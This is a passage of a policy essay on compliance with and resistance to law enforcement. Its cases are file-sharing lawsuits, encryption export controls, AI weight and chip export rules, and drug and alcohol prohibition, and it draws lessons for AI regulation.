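Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a single mother in Minnesota, was the first defendant to go to trial. In October 2007 a jury awarded the companies $222,000 for 24 songs, or $9,250 each. The judge ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions and urged Congress to lower such penalties. A second jury awarded $1.92 million, which the judge cut to $54,000, and a third awarded $1.5 million. In 2012 an appeals court restored the original $222,000. Another jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a graduate student,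 to pay $675,000 for 30 songs. The trial judge cut this to a tenth because she found it unconstitutionally excessive, but higher courts disagreed and the full sum stood.

Commentators and several musicians condemned the awards, and a Sony executive admitted to being shocked by one of them. But juries chose the amounts, and all three in Thomas-Rasset's case picked at least twelve times the $18,000 she would have owed at the usual minimum of $750 a song. Jurors, who heard all the evidence, were apparently less sympathetic to file sharers than people who read about the case.

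### Whether the lawsuits damaged respect for copyright

The music industry abandoned mass lawsuits at the end of 2008. Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste argue in *Copyright Backlash* (2011) that the lawsuits had been counterproductive, and they tested the idea on 404 students who had all downloaded music illegally. Rando Casermeiro describes the design in *Disuasión y piratería* (2019), a Spanish review of research on deterrence and copyright. In the first experiment, students read that the fine was either $20 or $20,000 and that the chance of detection was either 0.1% or 20%. In the second, some faced a $50 fine with a 20% chance of detection, and others a $10,000 fine with a 0.1% chance. The expected fine in the second experiment was $10 either way, so it isolates how people react to rare, heavy punishment compared with frequent, light punishment.

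Raising either the fine or the chance of detection made students more hostile to copyright, and raising both made them more hostile still. The effect was strongest among the heaviest downloaders. However, a heavy fine with a small chance of detection, roughly the RIAA's approach, also made students say they would download less. Depoorter and colleagues nonetheless conclude that tougher sanctions tend to increase infringement. The experiments support the claim that sanctions cause resentment much better than the claim that they increase infringement. They measured intentions just after students had read about an invented policy, so they can't show whether the resentment outlasts the fear. If it does, a short campaign of lawsuits could leave copyright owners worse off.

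Punishment doesn't always provoke resentment. In *The Law and Norms of File Sharing*, Feldman and Nadler (2006) asked college students about file sharing under different versions of the law. Students who read moral arguments against file sharing gave the same answers as a control group. But students thought file sharing would become less acceptable if the authorities shamed violators, for example by posting their names on a website, and they were less willing to share files if they could lose access to the university network. Both penalties were milder than a six-figure verdict and closer to students' everyday lives.

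Depoorter and Vanneste (2006) found yet another reaction among people who had never shared files. Severe sanctions didn't turn them against copyright, but information about enforcement strengthened their belief that others were downloading. Thornton and colleagues suggested almost the reverse about environmental managers, who seemed to take a fine against another firm as reassurance that cheats get caught. Lawsuits like the one against a 12-year-old, which the RIAA settled for $2,000, mostly lead the public to believe that everyone is sharing files.

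Over the longer run, students' disapproval of illegal downloading fell slightly. Depoorter and Van Hiel asked groups of students in 2003, 2011 and 2014 how immoral it was, on a scale where 9 meant very immoral. The average fell from 4.86 in 2003 to 4.08 in 2014. The study had no comparison group that had never heard of the lawsuits, so it can't show that the lawsuits caused the fall, but ten years of enforcement clearly hadn't persuaded students that copying was wrong.

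Depoorter and Van Hiel also gave students newspaper clippings about different kinds of enforcement and asked whether the music industry's policy was unjust and disproportionate, on a scale from 1 (fully agree) to 9 (fully disagree). The Thomas-Rasset verdict scored 4.09 and the mass lawsuits 5.47. The average student leaned slightly against calling the mass lawsuits unjust, even though the researchers had adapted that clipping from EFF's report. The industry's gentler replacement, under which internet providers sent customers up to six warnings, scored only slightly better, at 5.74. Depoorter and Van Hiel suspect that students disliked the monitoring. The size of the penalty may affect legitimacy less than the backlash argument implies, unless it reaches the level of the jury awards.

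### Whether people stopped sharing

In March 2003, 29% of internet users told Pew that they downloaded music. In November and December, after the first lawsuits, 14% of 1,358 people said so. Pew's researchers acknowledged that the publicity might have made people less willing to admit it. NPD Group, a market research firm, found that file sharing rose by 14% between September and November that year. By February 2004 Pew's figure was rising again, partly because more people were using legal download stores.

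EFF regards the later growth of peer-to-peer networks as proof the lawsuits failed. One monitoring firm counted an average of 8.9 million simultaneous users in June 2005 and about 10 million in May 2006. But more people were getting fast internet connections in those years, and the networks might have grown faster without the lawsuits. In IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008), even EFF lawyer Fred von Lohmann was sure the suits had deterred some people, though those people may have just switched to copying among friends.

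Swedish evidence is better because researchers could compare Sweden with its neighbours. Sharing copyrighted files was already illegal there, but copyright owners had no practical way to learn who was doing it. A law that took effect on 1 April 2009 let them ask a court to make internet providers identify customers. That day, Swedish internet traffic fell by almost 40%. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) used Norway and Finland as controls and estimated that the law cut traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months. File sharing was only part of all traffic, so it probably fell by more than 16%. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found no significant effect on cinema tickets or DVDs.

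After six months the effects had almost disappeared. Adermon and Liang think weak enforcement is the likely reason. Internet providers had challenged the law in court, and copyright owners were waiting for the outcome before pursuing more people.

Svensson and Larsson (2012), in *Intellectual property law compliance in Europe*, surveyed about a thousand Swedes aged 15 to 25 a few months before the law and a different thousand six months after it. The share who said they never downloaded illegally rose from 21.6% to 38.9%, and the share who did so daily fell from 10.6% to 6.4%. They also asked how much pressure people felt from parents, friends, teachers and others to obey, on a scale from 1 to 7. The pressure not to share files was at the bottom of the scale in both surveys. A similar study had found a pressure of 3.76 not to speed and 4.80 not to drive drunk. Svensson and Larsson conclude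 that young people stopped because they feared punishment.

One of their results fits that conclusion less well. The share of respondents who thought file sharing wrong merely because it was illegal rose from 24.0% to 30.1% after the state tightened enforcement. That share is close to a direct measure of legitimacy. The two groups of respondents were different people, and the second was a year younger on average, so the change may not mean much. But it doesn't support the idea that a credible threat automatically reduces respect for the law. Other Swedes were certainly angry. In the European elections that year, the Pirate Party, which campaigned for file sharing, won more than 7% of the Swedish vote.

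Under a 2009 French law known as Hadopi, people caught sharing files on peer-to-peer networks received two warnings before they risked legal action. Brett Danaher and colleagues, whose study Depoorter and Van Hiel cite, found that public awareness of the law raised iTunes sales by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold et al., 2014), a survey of French internet users, found no substantial deterrent effect. People who knew more about the law and about other sources of free content tended to move to unmonitored channels.

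Both studies could be right. Casual downloaders may have started buying songs while committed ones moved to where they were harder to detect. Rando Casermeiro describes an American experiment consistent with this, in which the threat of a penalty deterred light downloaders much more than heavy ones. The review concludes that deterrence is at best modestly effective against copyright infringement and probably a poor use of money.

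Svensson and Larsson point to a harm that these figures don't measure. When enforcement pushes people to learn how to hide online, they keep that skill, which makes other computer crimes harder to investigate. Larsson and Svensson (2010), in *Compliance or Obscurity*, treat online anonymity as a consequence of the fight against file sharing. This spillover doesn't depend on attitudes, since a person can respect every other law and still teach a friend how to avoid being traced.

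### Software without an operator

Programmers responded to the courts by changing what they built. Napster kept a central list of the files on each user's computer, and in 2001 an appeals court held that the company contributed to its users' infringement by supplying the "site and facilities" for it. By then, newer programs such as Grokster and Kazaa no longer depended on central servers. The lower courts ruled that Grokster was not liable, because a supplier had to know about a particular infringement while it could still act on that knowledge, and a company without a central server had no way to stop infringement.

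In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the supplier's purpose as well as its control. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for infringement, shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement by users. The decision made it hard to build a business on piracy, but it did much less about hobbyists who released neutral tools, promoted no illegal use and earned nothing. Wu compares programmers who design around the law to tax lawyers, who look for gaps between a law's goals and its wording.

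Designing such a tool also took little work. One unemployed programmer largely created BitTorrent, which became one of the most widely used systems, and EFF estimated in 2008 that most computer science students could assemble a file-sharing program in a few weeks. iMesh, BearShare and Kazaa cooperated with the record industry by agreeing to filter out infringing files, and unfiltered programs quickly overtook them. Developers who watched this could conclude that cooperating when others don't would put them at a disadvantage. The industry had won most of its cases against software companies, but it had also helped to replace firms that it could sue or negotiate with by software that had no operator.

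### The part played by cheap legal services

For much of the period, buying music online was less convenient than downloading it illegally. Record labels sold files with technical locks on copying, and the major labels did not all release part or all of their catalogues without these locks until 2007 and 2008. Even then, the international music industry's federation estimated that people downloaded 20 songs illegally for each one they bought.

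Streaming gave listeners a better alternative to file sharing. Swedish internet traffic returned to its old level within about a year of the 2009 law, but Svensson and Larsson say that much of the recovery seems to have come from services such as Spotify and YouTube. The recovery was therefore partly a move to lawful listening, but the gain in music sales also disappeared, which suggests that piracy recovered too. *The Decline of Online Piracy*, a later study, concludes that markets, rather than enforcement, drive infringement down.

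American students began using legal services without giving up piracy, at least at first. In 2014, 88 of the 95 illegal downloaders whom Depoorter and Van Hiel surveyed also used legal services. In 2015 nearly all students streamed from licensed services, but 42% of those who did also used unlicensed ones. Students' stated intention to download illegally in future hardly changed between 2011 and 2014. *Studies on file sharing*, a list of research kept by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net, includes a similar finding that half of French "digital pirates" also bought music or video online. Cutting off people who used peer-to-peer networks could therefore have shrunk the legal digital market by 27%.

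Cheap services didn't need to change anyone's mind about copyright. Students in 2014 thought illegal downloading was no more immoral than students had in 2003. If piracy still declined, as *The Decline of Online Piracy* reports, then people can come to follow a rule they don't respect when following it is easy enough.

### Which AI rules are comparable

The closest parallels are rules for people who download, modify and republish open-weight models, including the licence terms that many of them ignore. Like file sharers, these people probably often see little wrong in what they do. If a regulator punished only a handful of them, each penalty would look like bad luck, as it did with the RIAA's lawsuits. Rules that attach duties to whoever controls a model also encourage developers to give up control, as file-sharing developers did after Napster, because a developer who releases the weights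 can no longer monitor how people use them or withdraw the copies.

Frontier AI developers are in a different position from file sharers. A student can't build a replacement for one in a few weeks, and training the most capable models takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide. There are also few of these companies, so if a regulator fines only one, the others will think it was chosen deliberately, not at random. File sharers had no continuing relationship with the RIAA, whereas an AI regulator needs developers to keep answering its questions after it has fined them.

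Anyone designing a safe harbour for AI incidents can therefore learn more from the failure of Clean Slate than from the lawsuits. The RIAA promised leniency on behalf of people it couldn't bind. A developer deciding whether to report a dangerous failure will want to know whether other agencies or private plaintiffs could use the report against it, and a single regulator's promise may not rule that out.

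Making compliance easy may also matter more than the size of the fine. Spotify gave music listeners an easy lawful option, but much of the AI Act's paperwork has no equivalent, and for a small publisher complying is still slower than ignoring the rule. For the larger companies that the European Commission can now fine, the Swedish law gives a rough idea of how long a new threat works by itself. Swedes changed their behaviour the day the law took effect, but returned to their old habits within about six months, after seeing few cases.

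## Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only people with the right key can read it. For a long time its main users were soldiers, diplomats and banks. American law still treated strong encryption software as a munition in the mid-1990s, when ordinary people were starting to shop on the web. Anyone who wanted to send such software abroad needed a licence from the State Department, though people could sell and use it freely within the United States.

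*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an independent National Research Council study requested by Congress, concluded that the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption, so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages, and to make companies show the government what they were building.

Software companies mostly obeyed the controls, and some did more than the law required. Individuals often broke them, sometimes without noticing. The law also restricted sharing technical knowledge with foreigners, which left professors unsure whether they could teach cryptography to foreign students. The committee wrote that these restrictions were "not generally enforced".

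### Forty bits

A key is a number, and an attacker can try every possible key until the message becomes readable. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, 65,536 times as many.

In 1992 the government agreed with a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, that companies could export mass-market programs with little paperwork if the programs used 40-bit keys. The committee found no technical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Another condition set a 512-bit limit on the separate keys that programs use to agree on the 40-bit key. Those keys have to be much longer to be equally strong, because attackers have quicker methods than trying each one. The State Department published the conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

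In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA answered a public challenge to decrypt an order form encrypted by the exportable version of the Netscape web browser. He found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer. At about 830,000 keys a second, that computer would have needed 15 days to try every possible key, and about 2,750 years if the key had been 56 bits long.

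The limit also weakened software inside the United States, where it didn't apply. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version with strong encryption, but far more of them used the weak version because they could download it.

### The case against Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program strong enough that the law classed it as a munition. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a network of discussion groups with readers around the world. Zimmermann said other people had posted it, and he told users not to download it outside the United States. Federal prosecutors began investigating in 1993. A conviction would have meant 51 months in prison, according to *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* (Weise, 1996). On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone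 or giving a reason.

It wasn't clear that anybody had committed a crime. Mailing a disk abroad was plainly an export, but the committee found no formal document on whether posting a program to an American computer counted as one if a foreigner later downloaded it. The closest was a 1994 State Department letter, which suggested that a publisher could block foreign computers, or keep the program in a folder whose name changed every few minutes and post the current name next to a warning. The letter didn't bind the department, even towards the person who received it.

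The committee thought it understood why officials had pursued Zimmermann. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat, but 20 million might. The regulations did not mention the number of users, so prosecutors could use only the broad ban on unlicensed export against a program that was becoming popular. This looked to outsiders like selective enforcement against a well-known critic of the government's policy.

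Closing the case left the legal questions unsettled. The prosecutor, William Keane, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export", according to a post on Cypherpunks (1996), a mailing list for supporters of private communication. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), also warned in *News Release* that exporting encryption software was still illegal. Dubois guessed that the government might have feared losing in court, either on the meaning of "export" or on the constitution. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book about PGP, told Weise that prosecutors wanted to avoid bad publicity while keeping everyone scared.

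Bold programmers could take the outcome as permission, while cautious ones still didn't know what the law required. A trial might have angered more people, but it would have answered that question. These reactions come from Zimmermann's supporters and from journalists, so they're a poor guide to what programmers in general thought of the government.

### Books, foreign servers and the courts

The controls were hardest to defend when the same code existed on paper. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed working encryption programs, and American buyers also got them on a floppy disk. When the engineer Philip Karn asked for a ruling, the State Department allowed the book to be exported but not the disk. Cryptographers joked that officials must think terrorists can't type. The committee defended the distinction on the grounds that typing out the code adds an obstacle and a chance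 to make mistakes, and that such controls rely on many small obstacles. But it also judged that the policy looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme.

Activists used the exception for books. MIT's publishing house sold the PGP source code as a printed volume, whose foreword warned that it might not be exportable. Hortmann, a German mathematician who was scanning the book back into a computer, observed in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) that booksellers abroad ignored the warning. In 1997 volunteers carried the next version to Norway in 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that the finished program was already on a Dutch server, presumably after an illegal export. The volunteers may have despised the rule, but they still cared enough about the law to scan thousands of pages so that Europeans would have a lawful copy.

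Other programmers worked around the controls by keeping encryption software outside the United States. The volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, put its encryption software in a separate archive abroad. Companies also had lawful workarounds, such as selling a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which added the encryption and resold it. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced a partnership in which Chinese government scientists would write new encryption software, possibly stronger than what American firms could freely export.

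Three people challenged the controls in court, but no court ever finally struck them down. A judge dismissed Karn's suit in March 1996. The following month, in a suit brought by Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel held in the same case that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for a course, lost in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules.

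The government had been loosening the controls in stages. In late 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the President moved oversight of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The government also eased the rules for products with key recovery, a built-in way for authorised outsiders to obtain the key. In 1998 it relaxed the limits on 56-bit products and moved away from key recovery. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and people who published open-source encryption only had to notify the government.

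Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project* quotes the activist Ian Grigg, who saw the change as a tactical withdrawal from a position the government could no longer hold. He may be right about the government's motives, but that doesn't explain how programmers treated the next rule.

### What companies kept from the regulator

The committee pointed out that case-by-case licensing needs considerable trust between the regulator and the companies, because otherwise every refusal looks arbitrary. Nearly all the industry representatives it heard from complained that they couldn't predict decisions. Officials didn't have to give their reasons, some of which were secret, and companies had no independent body to appeal to. Companies often blamed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency that reviewed applications, for refusals the State Department had made on foreign-policy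 grounds.

NSA officials described their relations with companies as fairly harmonious. Several firms spoke to the committee only in confidence, because they feared public criticism would hurt their next licence application. The committee warned that a lack of protest did not amount to support.

Official statistics were misleading for a similar reason. Officials said they approved nearly every application, but companies said they didn't apply when officials had told them informally that a product would fail. Officials also reported quick decisions, but they started counting only when the formal application arrived, after any negotiation over product changes. An AI regulator that measures cooperation by the number of complaints, or by how quickly it clears models, could be misled in the same way. The committee didn't survey companies systematically, though, and a few told it they were comfortable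 with the system. Those that complained also stood to make money from looser rules.

*My life as an international arms courier* (Blaze, 1995) describes a cryptographer's attempt to obey the export rules when he took an encrypted telephone on a business trip to Europe, partly to find out what the process was like. The government had already approved that model for sale abroad, but travellers still needed a temporary licence. Blaze got one, but nobody at customs in New York had the form that had to go with it or knew where to get it. One official asked whether he was "the guy who wants to export the fancy gun". Customs signed his licence without the form, and he caught his flight.

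Blaze concluded that an individual traveller couldn't follow all the rules, and that officials probably wouldn't have noticed if he had just packed the telephone. He thought the rules absurd but found the officials sympathetic. Everyone who went abroad with encryption software on a laptop was technically breaking the law. The government promised in February 1994 to exempt personal use but took two years to do so, which even senior officials agreed was far too long.

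### A notice by email

The notification rule of 2000 worked among the larger open-source projects, which suggests that the controls had not destroyed their programmers' willingness to deal with the government.

Hartman set out the legal questions in *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive*, and the project waited for a lawyer's answers. Debian moved encryption into its main archive only in March 2002, more than two years after the rule change allowed it. Towns (2002) called the regulations a "twisty morass" in *Cryptographic software in main archive* but told developers how Debian would comply. Its software would hide each new package from the public until a notice had gone out by email, and volunteers would post printed copies of the notices every week.

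The Apache Software Foundation's *Handling cryptography within an ASF release* describes a similar routine at another large open-source organisation. Before publishing code that uses encryption, a project emails the Commerce Department and the NSA a link to a page listing the source code. One email per product is usually enough. Apache also makes its projects warn users that some countries restrict encryption, though it acknowledges that the American rule doesn't require this. In *EAR compliance and ECCN*, a discussion on the code-hosting site Bitbucket, a user advised a small project to send the notice to avoid any dispute, even though its encryption came from another company's software.

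Sending an email took almost no effort, and developers could tell when they had done enough. Blaze had been unable to finish complying even with a licence. The difference in effort probably explains more than any change in how programmers felt about the government. Debian had also obeyed the old rule, by keeping its encryption abroad, so its compliance after 2000 is weak evidence of how people who had ignored that rule behaved. The overall compliance rate is unknown, because hobbyists who had never heard of the notice left no record of failing to send it.

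On 29 March 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring email notices for most published encryption code, a change that the law firm Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) described as well received. Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption* explains that published code had often stayed under the licensing rules until its author sent the email, so a hobbyist who forgot to send it could technically have been exporting without a licence. After the change, only code using non-standard encryption needed a notice. The department expected 80% fewer emails, according to the law firm WSGR. Apache's instructions for its projects, last modified in 2019, still include sending them.

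### Security that companies left out

The old limits did harm long after they ended, mainly through the software of companies that had obeyed them. Many web servers kept the weak "export-grade" options after 2000, because old browsers might need them and few administrators thought to check. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that let an attacker on the network force some connections down to the 512-bit keys of the 1990s. When they announced FREAK, 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted such keys. For Logjam, the figure was 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Mistakes in browsers and in the design of the protocol also contributed, but both attacks relied on weak keys that existed only because of the export limits.

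The controls also discouraged security work that they didn't cover. They exempted software that only checks a user's identity, but the committee heard from a company that had removed all cryptography from a product, including identity checks, because it expected trouble over exports. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a widely used login system, removed its encryption code, along with the part that verified users. The committee expected small firms without lawyers to be most likely to give up on encryption features.

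These firms did less voluntary safety work because they feared a vague rule, not because they had lost respect for the law. The same could happen in AI if a developer thought a regulator might treat a published safety test as a dangerous disclosure.

The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because the American companies that dominated the market obeyed them. A rule that individuals ignore can therefore still work if most of the activity passes through a few firms that would risk too much by ignoring it. Critics argued that the controls had failed, citing the 1,181 encryption products that the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted worldwide by March 1996. But few foreign companies had built encryption into general-purpose software, and the committee found serious weaknesses in several of the specialist products, including a British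 program that accepted a one-character key.

### Model weights

Like encryption software, a model's weights (its trained parameters) are a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models and created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It exempted models whose weights the developer had published.

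The exemption avoided a repeat of the PGP case, but it also made the rule much weaker, because the rule did not cover the models that anyone abroad could download. Companies that keep their weights secret already guard them for commercial reasons, so the rule mostly required them to do what they wanted to do anyway.

In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the control on weights and most of the rest on 19 November 2026.

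This was forbearance in Holland's sense, since the government could have enforced the rule and chose not to. It also caused a kind of spillover through legal uncertainty rather than attitudes. Parts of the rule had restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises exporters, says companies could no longer be sure whether those parts still applied.

### Chips in other countries

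Chips are much easier to control than code. The National Research Council's committee noted in 1996 that governments could control encryption hardware much like ordinary weapons, while anyone could copy software perfectly and send it abroad over a telephone line. Copying an AI chip requires one of the world's most advanced factories, and training a leading model takes thousands of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times.

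But a Chinese firm can use chips it doesn't have by renting computing time from a data centre in a third country. The chips never move, and the results come back as data, as easily as PGP left the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule of 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls this way. It isn't clear that those companies had been breaking the law. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable.

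The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need licences too, except in sales to qualifying American-owned customers.

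Customs officers can inspect shipments, but only a data centre's operator can tell who is using its chips. Even the operator may not know, because customers can hide behind front companies, much as people use resellers and false accounts to get around limits on access to AI models. The control therefore depends on what operators find out and are willing to report. BIS can contact every large operator because there are few of them, but it could never contact everyone who had encryption on a laptop.

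Whether operators will cooperate depends partly on how they see the rule-maker. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. The rule is already in force, though the public can comment until January 2027.

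Data centres already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". To apply, an operator has to disclose business that the government may now regard as a past violation. File sharers faced a similar choice under Clean Slate, the record industry's amnesty, and few came forward. Operators have more reason to come forward, because they need American chips and the government can cut off their supply.

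## Drug prohibition

Drug laws carry some of the heaviest penalties in American law, and people break them on a far larger scale than travellers ever broke the encryption rules. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) reports that by 2005 about 46% of Americans aged 12 and over had ever used an illegal drug, and 8% had used one in the past month. About half a million drug offenders were in prison.

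Police officers enforce drug laws by stopping, searching and arresting people, which rarely happened to file sharers and programmers. So when people distrust the authorities, it is hard to tell whether they object to the ban or to the officers. A government commission faced this problem when it studied the American ban on alcohol (1920–1933).

### Alcohol and the Wickersham Commission

In his inaugural address in March 1929, President Herbert Hoover called "disregard and disobedience of law" the most malign danger facing the country. The National Archives' *The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement’s Report on Lawlessness* (2021) quotes the speech, in which Hoover blamed Prohibition for only part of the problem. He then appointed a commission under George Wickersham, a former attorney general.

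The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) describes how compliance with Prohibition declined. At first people broke the law cautiously, because nobody knew how well the federal government could enforce it. Soon after 1921 they found it much easier to break than they had supposed. Many opponents of the ban had obeyed it once it passed, and many moderate drinkers had gone along with it because they wanted to close the saloons. The commission thought that both groups turned against the law as they watched it fail and saw agents search homes without good grounds.

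The commission distinguished resentment of the ban from resentment of how officials enforced it. Some people saw no moral question in having a drink and disliked being forbidden to by the constitution, so better policing couldn't satisfy them. Other complaints were about unfairness. Agents could padlock a speakeasy far more easily than a large hotel. The rich drank good liquor at home, while poorer people risked poisoning from industrial alcohol that bootleggers had reprocessed. The government even collected income tax from bootleggers, which many citizens took as a kind of licence. The commission expected better-trained agents to improve public opinion where crude methods had caused the anger.

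The damage also spread to institutions that dealt with other laws. Federal courts had mostly handled large cases and had enjoyed unusual respect. Their liquor cases multiplied by seven in the first five years of Prohibition, and prosecutors in crowded cities cleared them by offering light penalties in return for guilty pleas. According to the commission, lawyers everywhere deplored the change in how people regarded the courts. This is close to spillover, but the evidence is lawyers' impressions, and overload may have caused the change as much as contempt for the liquor law did.

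The commission still opposed repeal in its published summary, and Hoover (1931) praised the report as "temperate and judicial". The country repealed the ban less than three years later.

### How much the bans reduced use

Nobody recorded sales of illegal alcohol, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They concluded that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then climbed to between 60% and 70% within several years. It barely changed just after repeal and later returned to roughly its old level.

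Miron became more sceptical in later work. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) found that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking, perhaps because forbidding alcohol made it more attractive or because bootleggers could sell it cheaply. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) found that state bans had little effect on deaths from liver disease, and suggested that federal restrictions before 1920 may have contributed to an earlier fall in those deaths. But Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that the ban held down drinking long after repeal. Americans clearly drank less in the early 1920s than a decade earlier, and the ban was probably part of the reason, but researchers still disagree about how much it contributed.

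A drug ban can reduce use even among people who don't respect it. MacCoun (1993), in *Drugs and the Law*, counted at least seven ways in which law affects drug use, some of them counterproductive. Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter developed this analysis in *Drug War Heresies* (2001), and MacCoun (2011), in *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"*, lists five of the mechanisms. Fear of punishment, stigma, higher prices and reduced availability discourage use, while the "forbidden fruit" effect makes drugs more appealing because they are banned. Price and availability don't depend on anyone's opinion of the law, so a smoker who thinks the cannabis ban is ridiculous still has to find a dealer and pay the higher price.

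These effects can be weak, however. MacCoun and Martin point out that American drug prices fell steeply while police and prosecutors were trying to raise them. Drug use among high-school seniors fell a long way between the late 1970s and 1992, but about half of that decline had reversed by 1996, although the number of drug prisoners kept rising.

The Dutch government kept cannabis illegal but publicly stopped punishing users in the 1970s. MacCoun reports little effect on use until coffee shops selling the drug spread in the 1980s. Between 1984 and 1992 the share of people who had used cannabis in the past month rose from 8.5% to 11.5%. MacCoun and Reuter attribute this to commercial promotion, which the authorities later restricted. By 2005 the Dutch used less cannabis than the Spanish, English, Italians or French. Alaska and South Australia let people grow a few plants at home, and the sparse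 data show no significant increase in use.

*Estimating the Non-Price Effects of Legalization on Cannabis Consumption* (MacCoun, 2010) forecast that legal sales could raise past-month use by 5% to 50%, even without a fall in price. With lower prices, use might nearly double. In the US federal household survey, past-month marijuana use rose from 7.3% of people aged 12 and over in 2012, when Colorado and Washington voted to legalise it, to 11.5% in 2019. It is hard to say how much of that rise came from legalisation, because the figures include states that kept the ban and use was already rising before 2012. Among high-school seniors, past-month use hardly changed.

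### The ban and the police

New York shows how far policing can depart from the written law. The state decriminalised possession of small quantities of marijuana in 1977, but police could still arrest people who had it in plain view. In the 1990s the city's police began to stop and search people aggressively over minor offences, hoping to find guns. *Pot as Pretext* (Geller and Fagan, 2010) gives inconsistent figures for the rise in marijuana arrests that followed, from a near doubling to a more than tenfold increase. In the decade from 1998, officers made more than 35,000 misdemeanour marijuana arrests a year, even though the law was more lenient than it had been before 1977.

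Geller and Fagan analysed 2.2 million police stops between 2004 and 2008. Officers enforced marijuana law more heavily in precincts with larger Black populations, even after the researchers accounted for crime, poverty and the overall number of stops. National surveys had found that white teenagers used marijuana at similar or higher rates. The stops also turned up few guns. Police found weapons in 0.49% of the 52,018 stops for suspected marijuana possession, or about 255 times in five years.

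Residents could have resented this policing whatever they thought of the marijuana ban. Geller and Fagan warn that it undermines the legitimacy of the police and may make people less willing to help officers, but they cite other research for this rather than measuring it themselves.

Changing a rule may not help much if police don't change how they work. Goldrosen's *Null Effects of a Progressive Prosecution Policy on Marijuana Enforcement* found no effect on how police enforced the law after prosecutors in New York City announced that they would stop charging some marijuana cases.

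The best evidence on the effects of distrust comes from Chicago. Kirk and Papachristos (2011), in *The Structural and Cultural Dynamics of Neighborhood Violence*, studied "legal cynicism", the view that the law and police are illegitimate, unresponsive and unable to keep people safe. They measured it by agreement with three statements in a 1994 and 1995 survey: that laws are made to be broken, that the police do a poor job of preventing crime in the neighbourhood, and that they can't keep order on its streets. They compared the answers with later homicide rates.

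More cynical neighbourhoods had more homicides between 1996 and 1998, even after the researchers accounted for poverty and other conditions. Cynicism also helped explain why killings stayed common in some areas while they fell steeply across the city. But neighbourhoods where people were more tolerant of violence and rule-breaking did not have more homicides. Kirk and Papachristos think people in cynical neighbourhoods mostly believed in the law itself, but some settled disputes by force because they saw no point in calling the police.

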